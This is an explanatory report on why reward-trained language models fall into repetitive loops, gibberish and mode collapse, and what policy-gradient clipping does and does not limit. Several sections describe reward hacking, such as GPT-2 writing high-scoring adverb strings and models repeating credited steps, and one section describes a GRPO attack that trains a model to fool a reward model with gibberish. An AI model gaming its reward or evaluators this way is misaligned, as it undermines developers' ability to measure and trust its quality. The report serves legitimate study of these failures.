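# Repetitive loops and gibberish in reward-trained language models, and whether policy-gradient clipping prevents them

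## How a language model is trained on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces texts and a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, whose developers rewarded the kind of answer people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) names OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as the first models trained successfully with a variant that rewards correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems.

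Training on a reward can also make a model repeat a few words endlessly or produce meaningless strings of words, sometimes while its reward is high. Both are called degenerate output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists repetitive loops and mixed languages among the results of applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Most of the common algorithms use ratio clipping as a safeguard against excessive change to the model. Whether clipping prevents degenerate output depends on exactly what it limits.

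### Tokens, the softmax and the policy

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given a prompt and whatever text follows it so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

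$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Exponentiation makes every number positive, and division by the total makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "blue", "grey" and "green", and the text so far were "The sky is". Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. No token gets a probability of zero, so every string of tokens, however senseless, is a possible output. Since the total is always 1, one token's probability can rise only if the probability of at least one other token falls.

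To write a text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, computes new probabilities and draws again. It stops at a special end-of-sequence token or at a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

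In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe a language model as a policy whose situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and whose action is the next token. That token is added to the end of the text to form the next situation. The reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the score for the completed text. Many implementations instead treat the entire answer as a single action. Lambert stresses that a textbook policy starts out random, whereas a language model already writes well when reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore make its writing worse.

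### Where the reward comes from

Developers train a reward model to score qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, the score, and train it until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a 2-point lead gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

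A reward model returns a number for any string of tokens, including strings very different from the ones people compared to create its training data. For example, Lambert notes that when a length limit regularly cuts answers off, the reward model's scores become unpredictable because its training data lacks texts of that kind.

When a program can check the answer, developers can use the result as the reward instead of using a reward model. This is called a verifiable reward. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a few lines of code extract the final number from its answer, compare it with 77, and return a reward of 1 if they match. For a programming task, the checker runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs and returns 1 if every test passes, or in some setups a fraction for partial success. A model can't easily get this reward without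 passing the check, but the check may cover very little. The code in Lambert's example ignores the text before the final number, so a correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the reasoning is ten clear lines or ten muddled pages.

Either source usually gives the whole text a single score, even if it is a thousand tokens long, with no indication of which tokens raised or lowered the score.

### The objective and its gradient

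Write x for a prompt, y for a text, R(x, y) for the reward and π for the policy. Training on a bare reward seeks the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

which is the average reward over prompts drawn from the training set D and texts drawn from the policy. Fluency, variety and plain sense count here only in so far as R measures them.

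Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible texts. A sample has to stand in for them. But the optimiser needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, and one cannot differentiate a random draw. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round the problem with a piece of school calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the objective turns the gradient into an average over sampled texts, which a computer can estimate:

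$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(R(x, y) - b(x)\big) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The last term in the formula is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the token at position t more probable, given the text before it. Summing over all positions gives the direction that makes the whole text more probable. The bracket in front is the advantage, which measures how much better the text did than expected. The update raises the text's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and an advantage further from zero produces a larger change. The reward enters only as a multiplier, and the optimiser never differentiates it, so it can come from a neural network, a unit test or any other procedure that returns a number.

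The baseline b(x) estimates the reward that the policy normally gets on that prompt. Subtracting it from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and the baseline's contribution averages out to zero. For this to hold, Han and Hu write, the baseline for a given prompt must not depend on the text whose reward it adjusts.

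Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise. Suppose all rewards on some prompt lie between 10 and 11. Without a baseline, training strongly raises the probability of every sampled text, including the poor ones. The better texts get a slightly stronger increase, but this difference only becomes clear when averaged over a great many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, training raises the probability of the better texts and lowers that of the worse ones from the start.

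### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. Each training step used 32 questions and 512 answers, or 16 answers per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, was 1, so the answers were sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities.

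Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to one such question, and a checker gives the 4 right answers a reward of 1 and the 12 wrong ones a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Strictly, this baseline breaks Han and Hu's condition, because the average includes the answer's own reward. They show that this only scales the gradient by a constant factor, here 15/16, compared with a baseline that leaves that reward out.) If all 16 answers were right, or all 16 were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the gradient. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

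The optimiser then takes one or more gradient steps on the batch; Lambert says one to four is common. The updated policy then generates a new set of answers, and the process repeats.

*ARCA* (2026), a paper on dividing credit among tokens, describes the usual way to train without a learned estimate of each token's worth, which is to give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a pointless repeated phrase, training therefore favors the phrase as well as the reasoning by pushing up the probability of both. Other samples may cancel this effect if the phrase appears as often in wrong answers, but that isn't guaranteed with 16 answers to a question.

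The rest of this report mostly concerns two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps per batch, using a clipped objective that removes the incentive to move a sampled token's probability beyond a set range. It also trains an additional network to estimate a separate advantage for each token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the additional network. It computes advantages from a group of answers, as in the example above, then divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

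Because of that last division, training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. When 4 of 16 answers are right, the division raises the advantage of each right answer from +0.75 to about +1.7. When only one of 16 is right, that answer's advantage is just under 4. Lambert notes that some researchers regard this as a bias and leave the division out, but he adds that the rare successes may be the ones most worth learning from.

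### Three models to keep apart

Training involves up to three versions of the language model at once, and much confusion about clipping comes from mixing them up.

| Model | When it changes | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Policy being updated | At every gradient step | The model under training |
| Sampling policy | Once per round | Wrote the texts in the current batch |
| Reference model | Normally never | Fixed copy from before reinforcement learning; the KL penalty, a cost for drifting, measures distance from it |

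Programmers often call the sampling policy the "old" policy, which makes it easier to confuse with the reference model. Lambert warns, next to a code listing for PPO, that the probabilities stored at sampling time are not necessarily those of the reference model.

At the first gradient step of a round, the policy being updated and the sampling policy are the same model. From the second step on they differ, so the batch is slightly out of date. Algorithms such as PPO correct for this by weighting each sampled token by the probability ratio, which is its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the sampling policy. If the probability of "blue" has gone from 0.5 to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4, and the token counts 1.4 times as much. The correction is incomplete because, as Han and Hu observe, token-by-token ratios adjust for the choice of token at each position but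 not for the preceding text, which still comes from the sampling policy.

In practice there is often a gap even at the first step, because laboratories generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give different token probabilities from identical parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this training-inference mismatch on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio of the two probabilities was highly volatile for low-probability tokens.

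Clipping uses the ratio between the policy being updated and the sampling policy, and does not involve the reference model. Because the sampling policy changes every round, the policy being updated can stay close to it throughout training and still end up far from where training began.

### Entropy, KL divergence and total variation

We need a measure to make "close" and "a long way" precise. In the earlier three-token example, one round of training might change the probabilities of "blue", "grey" and "green" from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) under the sampling policy μ to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the updated policy π.

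Entropy describes a single distribution. It measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Entropy over three tokens is highest, at 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. In the example, it falls from 1.03 to 0.80 nats. A policy that gave "blue" a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each would have an entropy of 0.11 nats, and would almost always choose "blue" at that point.

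KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions. It is the average, over tokens drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\mu_i}$$

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085 nats. Swapping π and μ changes it to 0.092 nats. The KL divergence has no upper limit.

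Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it never exceeds 1. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here that is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2, which is the probability that "blue" gained from the other two tokens. Qi and colleagues use an equivalent form based on the probability ratio, which is half the ratio's average distance from 1 over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. The ratios here are 1.4, 0.67 and 0.5. Their average distance from 1, weighted by the sampling policy's probabilities, is 0.4, and half of that is again 0.2.

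By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence (in the example, 0.04 against 0.046, with the divergence taken from μ to π), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. The reverse does not hold, because adding the same amount of probability to a token produces a much larger KL divergence when the token was very rare before. Suppose one token rises from 0.001 to 0.1 while all others shrink in proportion. The total variation is 0.099 and KL(π‖μ) is 0.37 nats. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.199 instead, the total variation is still 0.099, but KL(π‖μ) is only 0.04 nats.

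## What degenerate output looks like, and two ways training produces it

Degenerate output comes in two forms. In a repetitive loop, a model writes the same word, phrase or passage over and over, often until it reaches the length limit. Gibberish is text that makes no sense in any language, even if every token is an ordinary word. In mode collapse, a separate fault that often accompanies these two, the model gives nearly the same output whatever the prompt or random seed, though that output may be fluent.

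### Telling the three apart

A loop is repetition that serves no purpose. When someone asks for song lyrics, a refrain after each verse is appropriate, but a model that repeats the same four lines for the rest of the page is in a loop. A program that counts repeated phrases would flag both, so someone has to judge whether the repetition serves a purpose.

Text is gibberish if nobody who knows the language could work out a meaning. A page of Finnish or computer code can look like nonsense to someone who reads neither and still be meaningful.

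Mode collapse can occur without gibberish, and detecting it requires comparing a model's answers to different prompts. Suppose a model answers every prompt with the same polite paragraph advising the user to consult an expert. Someone who saw that paragraph only once, in reply to a medical question, would find nothing wrong with it.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a measured case in which the language model Qwen 2.5 14B was trained to turn written descriptions of processes into formal models. The reward depended partly on 16 syntax rules. When invalid outputs received a reward of 0, Qwen settled on one small template that satisfied about 12 of the rules, and used it for both simple and complex descriptions. Its syntax scores clustered at 0.750, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. When invalid outputs received −1 instead,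 Qwen did not converge on a template. Milder cases are common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews reports of models whose answers narrowed to a few styles or meanings even though several different answers would have been valid.

### GPT-2 without a KL penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) contains a clear early example of all three faults, in a language model far weaker than current ones. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added 24 more. They first trained a small separate network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was this classifier's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives to "positive". A score of 0 means a probability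 of 50 per cent, and the score has no upper limit.

In the main experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy near the pretrained model. To show what happens without it, the researchers also trained a policy on the bare score. They print two continuations for each of three unrelated prompts, which concern a woman's love for a man, a remark about someone's clothes and an aircraft that exploded. All six continuations are the same:

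> ! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!

The policy's average score was about +8.0, which corresponds to 99.97 per cent positive. Its output repeats words without forming sentences and does not depend on the prompt. The classifier was trained on reviews written by people, not on text like this. Ziegler and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid.

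They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over more texts, with a target of 30 nats. If that figure covers the whole 24-token continuation, as the paper's KL figures do, it comes to 1.25 nats per token, about the uncertainty of a choice among three or four equally likely tokens. The bonus reduced the mode collapse, so the six printed continuations now differ from one another, but all are gibberish and all contain the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The average score was again about +8.0.

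Both runs used PPO with clipping, and the policy still ended in gibberish. The researchers took four gradient steps on each batch of 1,024 continuations, with two million continuations in total, or about 1,950 rounds. The paper lists a few settings and says the rest kept the software's default values. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed study of the code that OpenAI released, gives the clip coefficient as 0.2, which sets the range for a token's probability ratio at 0.8 to 1.2.

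Hugging Face also ran the original code with the KL penalty on and recorded the first two epochs of training. Clipping affected only about 0.46 per cent of the ratios, which ran from 0.74 to 1.23. So at least at the start of a penalised run, almost every update was already within the clipping range. Clipping was not enough to prevent the gibberish in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, but they did not report a version without clipping, so we cannot tell whether clipping delayed it.

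### Stray characters in a short story

More recent cases can be much less obvious. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. In their baseline, a judge model scored each story from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric of qualities such as plot coherence and character depth. The training reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model's stories showed no consistent improvement as training went on. Averaged over five runs, the win rate levelled off at roughly 55 to 65 per cent, so training had made the stories somewhat better before progress stopped.

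Some of these stories contained tokens that don't belong in an English sentence. One introduces a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for `__+#`" and then continues normally with a list of lost heirlooms and missing cats. During training, the software sampled only from the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and excluded the less probable of those once the others covered 80 per cent of the probability. If it used the same settings to write this story, the trained policy must have ranked the stray characters among the most probable continuations.

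Motwani and colleagues attribute the characters to reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. This explanation is plausible, but a single example can't show whether the characters raised the judge's score or simply didn't lower it.

The evidence on repetition is more systematic. An n-gram repetition score rises when the same runs of n consecutive words recur. The original model scored 11.51 and the model trained on the static rubric scored 13.58, an 18 per cent increase that is far from an endless loop. The researchers' own method, which has the judge compare stories in pairs and adds a new criterion every 100 steps, lowered the score to 7.52. The paper's training objective includes clipping and no KL penalty, and the researchers kept most settings the same across methods, so the difference in repetition most likely comes from the reward.

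### When the reward stays high and when it falls

The GPT-2 and short-story runs both ended with a high reward and are cases of reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on new prompts, but its score no longer tracks quality.

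One way to detect this is to split a set of human comparisons in half and train a separate reward model on each half. The first supplies the reward, and the second is used only to check the results. In an example that Lambert reproduces, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. Researchers have plotted a similar curve for summaries. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion each, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

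A model can earn reward by looping. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a mathematical task that gives partial credit for correct intermediate steps. It reports that policies trained on such rewards frequently repeat early steps that are known to earn credit. The reward therefore deducts 0.3 from a response that loops without reaching the exact answer, so a response that earned 0.4 for its steps would drop to 0.1. A looping response that reaches the right answer in the required format still gets the full reward of 1.

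In a training collapse, by contrast, the optimisation breaks down and the reward itself falls. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a collapse in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, during training with DAPO, a descendant of GRPO that also uses clipping. Within the first 60 steps, the loss and gradient spiked, accuracy dropped to zero, and so did the reward for correct formatting, which means the answers no longer had even the required layout.

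The researchers repeated the run with the same random seeds, and this time it did not collapse. Identical seeds do not guarantee identical runs on parallel hardware, because rounding can differ slightly, and such a difference may have caused the first collapse. Restarting is less likely to help with over-optimisation, because the same kind of bad output will still earn a high reward.

Loops can also accompany a collapse. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called mSearch-R1 whose reward fell sharply from about step 160. Its answers also grew uncontrollably longer, which the paper calls a common symptom of reasoning loops. Developers therefore need the training logs to tell which of the two processes produced a sample of looping text.

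### Reading the logs

The two most useful measures are the reward and a quality check not used in training, such as human comparisons or a held-out test. The other measures give supporting evidence.

| Measure | Reward over-optimisation | Training collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | High or still rising | Falls, sometimes to zero |
| Held-out quality | Stalls or falls while the reward rises | Falls with the reward |
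| Entropy | Often declines gradually | May drop towards zero or shoot up |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Tends to grow with the reward | May jump if a huge gradient changes the model |
| Response length | Drifts towards whatever length earns more | May run to the limit or shrink to almost nothing |
| N-gram repetition | Rises if the reward favours or tolerates it | Rises if the model falls into loops |

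Researchers can't detect over-optimisation from the reward alone. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library used in this kind of training, says the overall reward should keep rising if training is working, but GPT-2's reward also rose as it learned to write strings of adverbs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and test results diverge like this, Verma recommends first examining each component of the reward separately and checking how the model behaves.

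The manual also recommends watching the probability ratio, which should stay around 1.0. Values such as 2.0, 1,000 or 0.1 mean that a single round is changing the policy too drastically. The ratio helps detect an unstable run, but it may stay near 1.0 even when the policy is over-optimised, because it compares the policy only with the version that generated the latest batch.

Entropy is harder to interpret. A policy in a tight loop has very low entropy, because it is nearly certain of each next token. If entropy rises sharply, the policy is choosing tokens more and more at random, which also leads to gibberish. Verma treats a collapse in entropy followed by an explosion as a separate symptom. *JustRL* (2025) reports a healthy run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4 over 4,000 steps, while its entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 in the later stages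 with no lasting trend. In the story-writing experiment, entropy ended at 73 per cent of its starting value under the static rubric and 93 per cent under the researchers' own method.

But output with normal entropy can still be nonsense. The entropy bonus for GPT-2 targeted about 1.25 nats per token, which is inside *JustRL*'s healthy range, and the model wrote gibberish. The models and tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the example shows why measuring entropy can't replace reading the output.

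KL divergence from the reference model can help separate a fluent stock answer from gibberish. If a policy always writes the same text, its divergence is the negative logarithm of that text's probability under the reference model. For a text of 24 tokens, the divergence is 55 nats if the reference model gives each token a probability of 0.1, and 221 nats if it gives each one 0.0001. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in their runs on human preferences with a KL penalty. In Hugging Face's reproduction with a larger GPT-2, the divergence in one run spiked to 17.5 nats. Scores also spiked in these experiments, which the Hugging Face team interpreted as a sign of over-optimisation.

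Response length can be an early warning sign. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on a single example whose reward favoured bare final answers. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 in 58 steps, mostly within the first 20, and accuracy on several mathematics tests fell afterwards. But a shorter answer can be an improvement. In the *JustRL* run, average length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 while the reward rose.

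*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a training run as collapsed only if the average length of the reasoning falls below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on the mathematics test MATH-500, and accuracy stays at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 consecutive steps. This definition suits the paper's experiments, which penalised long answers, but it would miss a model that loops until it reaches the length limit.

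An n-gram count would detect that model's repetition. In GPT-2's nine-word string of adverbs, two of the eight adjacent word pairs repeat an earlier pair. The count would miss gibberish in which the words keep changing. It would also miss mode collapse if developers applied it to each answer separately, since a stock answer may contain no repeated phrases. To detect mode collapse, they have to count the phrases shared by answers to different prompts.

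## Why maximising a bare reward favours a single text

For any one prompt, the policy with the highest possible average reward writes the same text every time. When the reward comes from a reward model, there are good reasons to expect that text to be nonsense. The argument runs as follows:

1. Average reward is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring text, or on several texts that tie for the top score.
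2. A reward model's scores are accurate only for texts similar to those in its training data.
3. There are so many possible strings of tokens that some strings unlike the training data score higher than every good text.
4. So the top-scoring text is probably not a good one.

Premise 1 alone leads to mode collapse, even if the reward is perfect. Gibberish needs premises 2 and 3 as well.

### One text per prompt

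For a single prompt, the objective is a weighted average of the scores of all possible texts, with the policy's probabilities as the weights:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

Moving a probability of δ from text A to text B changes this average by δ × (R(B) − R(A)). The change depends only on the two scores, so the last percentage point brings as large a gain as the first. As long as any lower-scoring text has some probability left, moving it to the top-scoring text raises the average. (The softmax never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so training can approach this maximum without reaching it.)

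Suppose a model can produce three jokes, which score 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8. Its average reward is 4.9 if it produces each joke equally often, and 5.0 if it always produces the first. Maximising average reward therefore favours always producing the first joke, even though a user who asks for another will get the same one again.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this "distribution collapse". They stress that even if the scores matched human preferences exactly, the optimal policy would still produce only the highest-scoring text. Better exploration would not help either, because the optimum stays the same even if training samples every possible string equally often. They concede that for a task such as translation, a user may want only the best output. But the range of a model's outputs also reflects its uncertainty, and collapse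 removes that information.

Korbak and colleagues cite reports of less varied and less fluent text after reward training, in work ranging from translation to code generation. Premise 1 explains the loss of variety but not the loss of fluency, since under a perfect reward the one remaining text would be good.

Under premise 1, the optimal policy produces one text per prompt, and these texts can all differ. They are all the same only if one string scores best after every prompt, which may be roughly what happened with GPT-2's string of adverbs.

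### Why the winning text may be nonsense

Reward models learn from comparisons of readable texts, which give almost no guidance on how to score unreadable ones. GPT-2's continuations were 24 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^113 strings of that length. Even if a writer could choose among 100 sensible tokens at every position, only 10^48 of those strings would be sensible. If the reward model wrongly scored just one nonsense string in 10^50 above every good text, there would still be about 10^63 such strings.

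Counting alone can't prove premise 3, because a reward model might give every nonsense string a low score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested this on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They used GRPO to train a second language model to raise the reward model's scores. Before passing each text to the reward model, they replaced every ordinary token with another, using a fixed random permutation of the vocabulary. The reward model would therefore receive gibberish even when the second model wrote fluent text.

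| Text given to the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Permuted text before training | −18.15 |
| Answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 | +17.48 |
| Permuted text after training | +43.78 |

After training, all 800 gibberish texts scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. In response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the gibberish text repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. From that difference, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people would prefer GPT-5's story about once in 500,000 comparisons.

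The low scores for random tokens are consistent with premise 3, which requires only that a tiny fraction of nonsense strings score very highly. The high-scoring ones seem to be rare and fragile. In a variant of the attack with a different token mapping, the full 2,048-token texts scored above 30 on average. Removing the last 256 tokens lowered the average to about 7, well below GPT-5's.

### A fluent answer against a nonsense string

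For example, a prompt might have a fluent answer with a reward of 2 and a nonsense string with a reward of 8, while all other responses score below 2. The reference model writes the fluent answer with a probability of 0.01 and the nonsense string with a probability of 10^-12.

The fluent answer has a reward of 2, and the nonsense string has a reward of 8. A policy that writes the string with probability p and the answer otherwise has an expected reward of 2 + 6p, which is highest when p is 1. This calculation doesn't use the reference model's probabilities. Always writing the string would still be optimal if its starting probability were 10^-100, or if its reward were 2.01. The objective depends on the starting probabilities only if it includes an additional term, such as a KL penalty.

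They do affect which text training is likely to reach. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million answers. If all of them had been responses to this one prompt, the nonsense string would have had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of appearing at least once. The fluent answer would initially have appeared about five times in every batch of 512. Training can't directly reinforce a text that the policy never produces, so a real run would probably settle on the fluent answer and make the nonsense string even rarer.

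However, a policy can reach a high-scoring string gradually. An update that makes one text more probable also affects similar texts, so the policy can move through a series of strings, each a little stranger and higher-scoring than the last. GPT-2 went from book prose to its string of adverbs within two million samples. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average score rose by more than 60 points through ordinary GRPO updates, with clipping and without a KL penalty.

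That experiment made nonsense unusually easy to find, since the permutation turned even the first samples into gibberish. The researchers note that an earlier attack on reward models, which used reinforcement learning without a permutation, found high-scoring texts that people could still read. A model that starts out fluent may therefore find a readable way to inflate its score before it finds gibberish.

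### Texts with equal rewards

Premise 1 allows for ties. If two texts share the top score, the average reward is the same however the policy divides its probability between them, so the policy could in principle keep producing both. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, because their scores are decimal numbers. If two equally good answers score 2.000 and 2.001, the optimal policy writes only the second. But ties are common when a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1.

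*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that training tends to eliminate all but one of the tied options anyway. Its analysis concerns outcomes, such as distinct solutions to a problem, however the model words them. It assumes an idealised policy with one logit per outcome and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. If p is an outcome's probability and a its advantage over the current average reward, then for any two outcomes i and j

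$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Each outcome's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Probability is a factor because the policy samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often.

Suppose correct solutions A and B have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.16 and B's at 0.08. According to the equation, A goes from twice as likely as B to about eight times as likely by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent.

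The same equation shows why the nonsense string in the earlier example is hard to reach. If the average reward starts near 0, the fluent answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.02 and the string's at 8 × 10^-12, which is 2.5 billion times slower.

If every outcome had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change, so the paper goes too far in claiming that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. A can become more likely relative to B only while worse outcomes remain, and this shift slows as they disappear. For tied outcomes, the narrowing comes from the way gradient ascent climbs towards the maximum. The paper attributes it to the objective, but average reward does not favour A over B.

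The essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes more of the collapse to the update rule. It proposes a rule that provides only a finite amount of reinforcement, and describes a case with two actions worth 10 and 100 in which the policy does not collapse onto the action worth 100. This is compatible with premise 1, because a policy that sometimes chooses the action worth 10 is not maximising its average reward.

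In one of the paper's experiments, a policy trained with GRPO moved across a grid towards one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to the first endpoint and seven to the second. The policy reached both endpoints early in training, but eventually reached the first nearly 100 per cent of the time, despite an entropy bonus. If the same happens in language, a solution that a model can word in many ways has an advantage over an equally good one with few wordings.

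To counter this, the researchers divide each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. If 12 of 16 answers give solution A and 4 give solution B, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for A and 4 for B. They tested this by training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on puzzles with several valid solutions, each worth a reward of 1. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model found 44, 90 and 61 per cent of the valid solutions, compared with 16, 32 and 10 per cent with ordinary GRPO.

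Some of ordinary GRPO's narrowness here may come from the pretrained model, because these runs included a KL penalty. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that under such a penalty, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded texts the same relative probabilities as the reference model does.

Dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency restores variety but can't correct a bad reward. In theory, it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If the only outcomes were the fluent answer, with a reward of 2, and the nonsense string, with a reward of 8, the model would produce the nonsense 80 per cent of the time.

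### When a program checks the answer

A verifiable reward undermines premise 3. If the highest possible reward is 1 and every correct answer gets it, no nonsense string can score higher than a correct answer. In many tasks nonsense scores lower. For example, a program made of random tokens won't pass any tests.

Responses can tie when the check covers only part of the text. In Lambert's prime-number example, a page of gibberish that ends in 77 would also earn the full reward, so the reward neither favours nor discourages gibberish. As in other ties, the response that starts out more probable has the advantage, and a pretrained model is far more likely to reach 77 through readable arithmetic.

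Some developers use a language model as the checker, for example when correct answers can take many forms. Premise 2 then applies again. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a single colon was enough to get a high mark from a language model judge, and other work in which empty characters or malformed tokens exposed weaknesses in such checkers. If the mark has a maximum, nonsense can at best tie with an answer that gets full marks, but it can beat good answers that get less.

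### An early experiment with summaries

The OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) measured how human ratings change as a policy gets better at satisfying a reward model. The researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For this experiment, they used an early reward model, trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, to train a series of policies with PPO. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, so that some policies stayed near the starting model and others moved far away. People then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

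Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, the predicted reward kept rising while people's ratings fell, and eventually the predictions were the opposite of human preferences. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Quality therefore peaked at about the score above which the reward model would have had almost no human-written examples.

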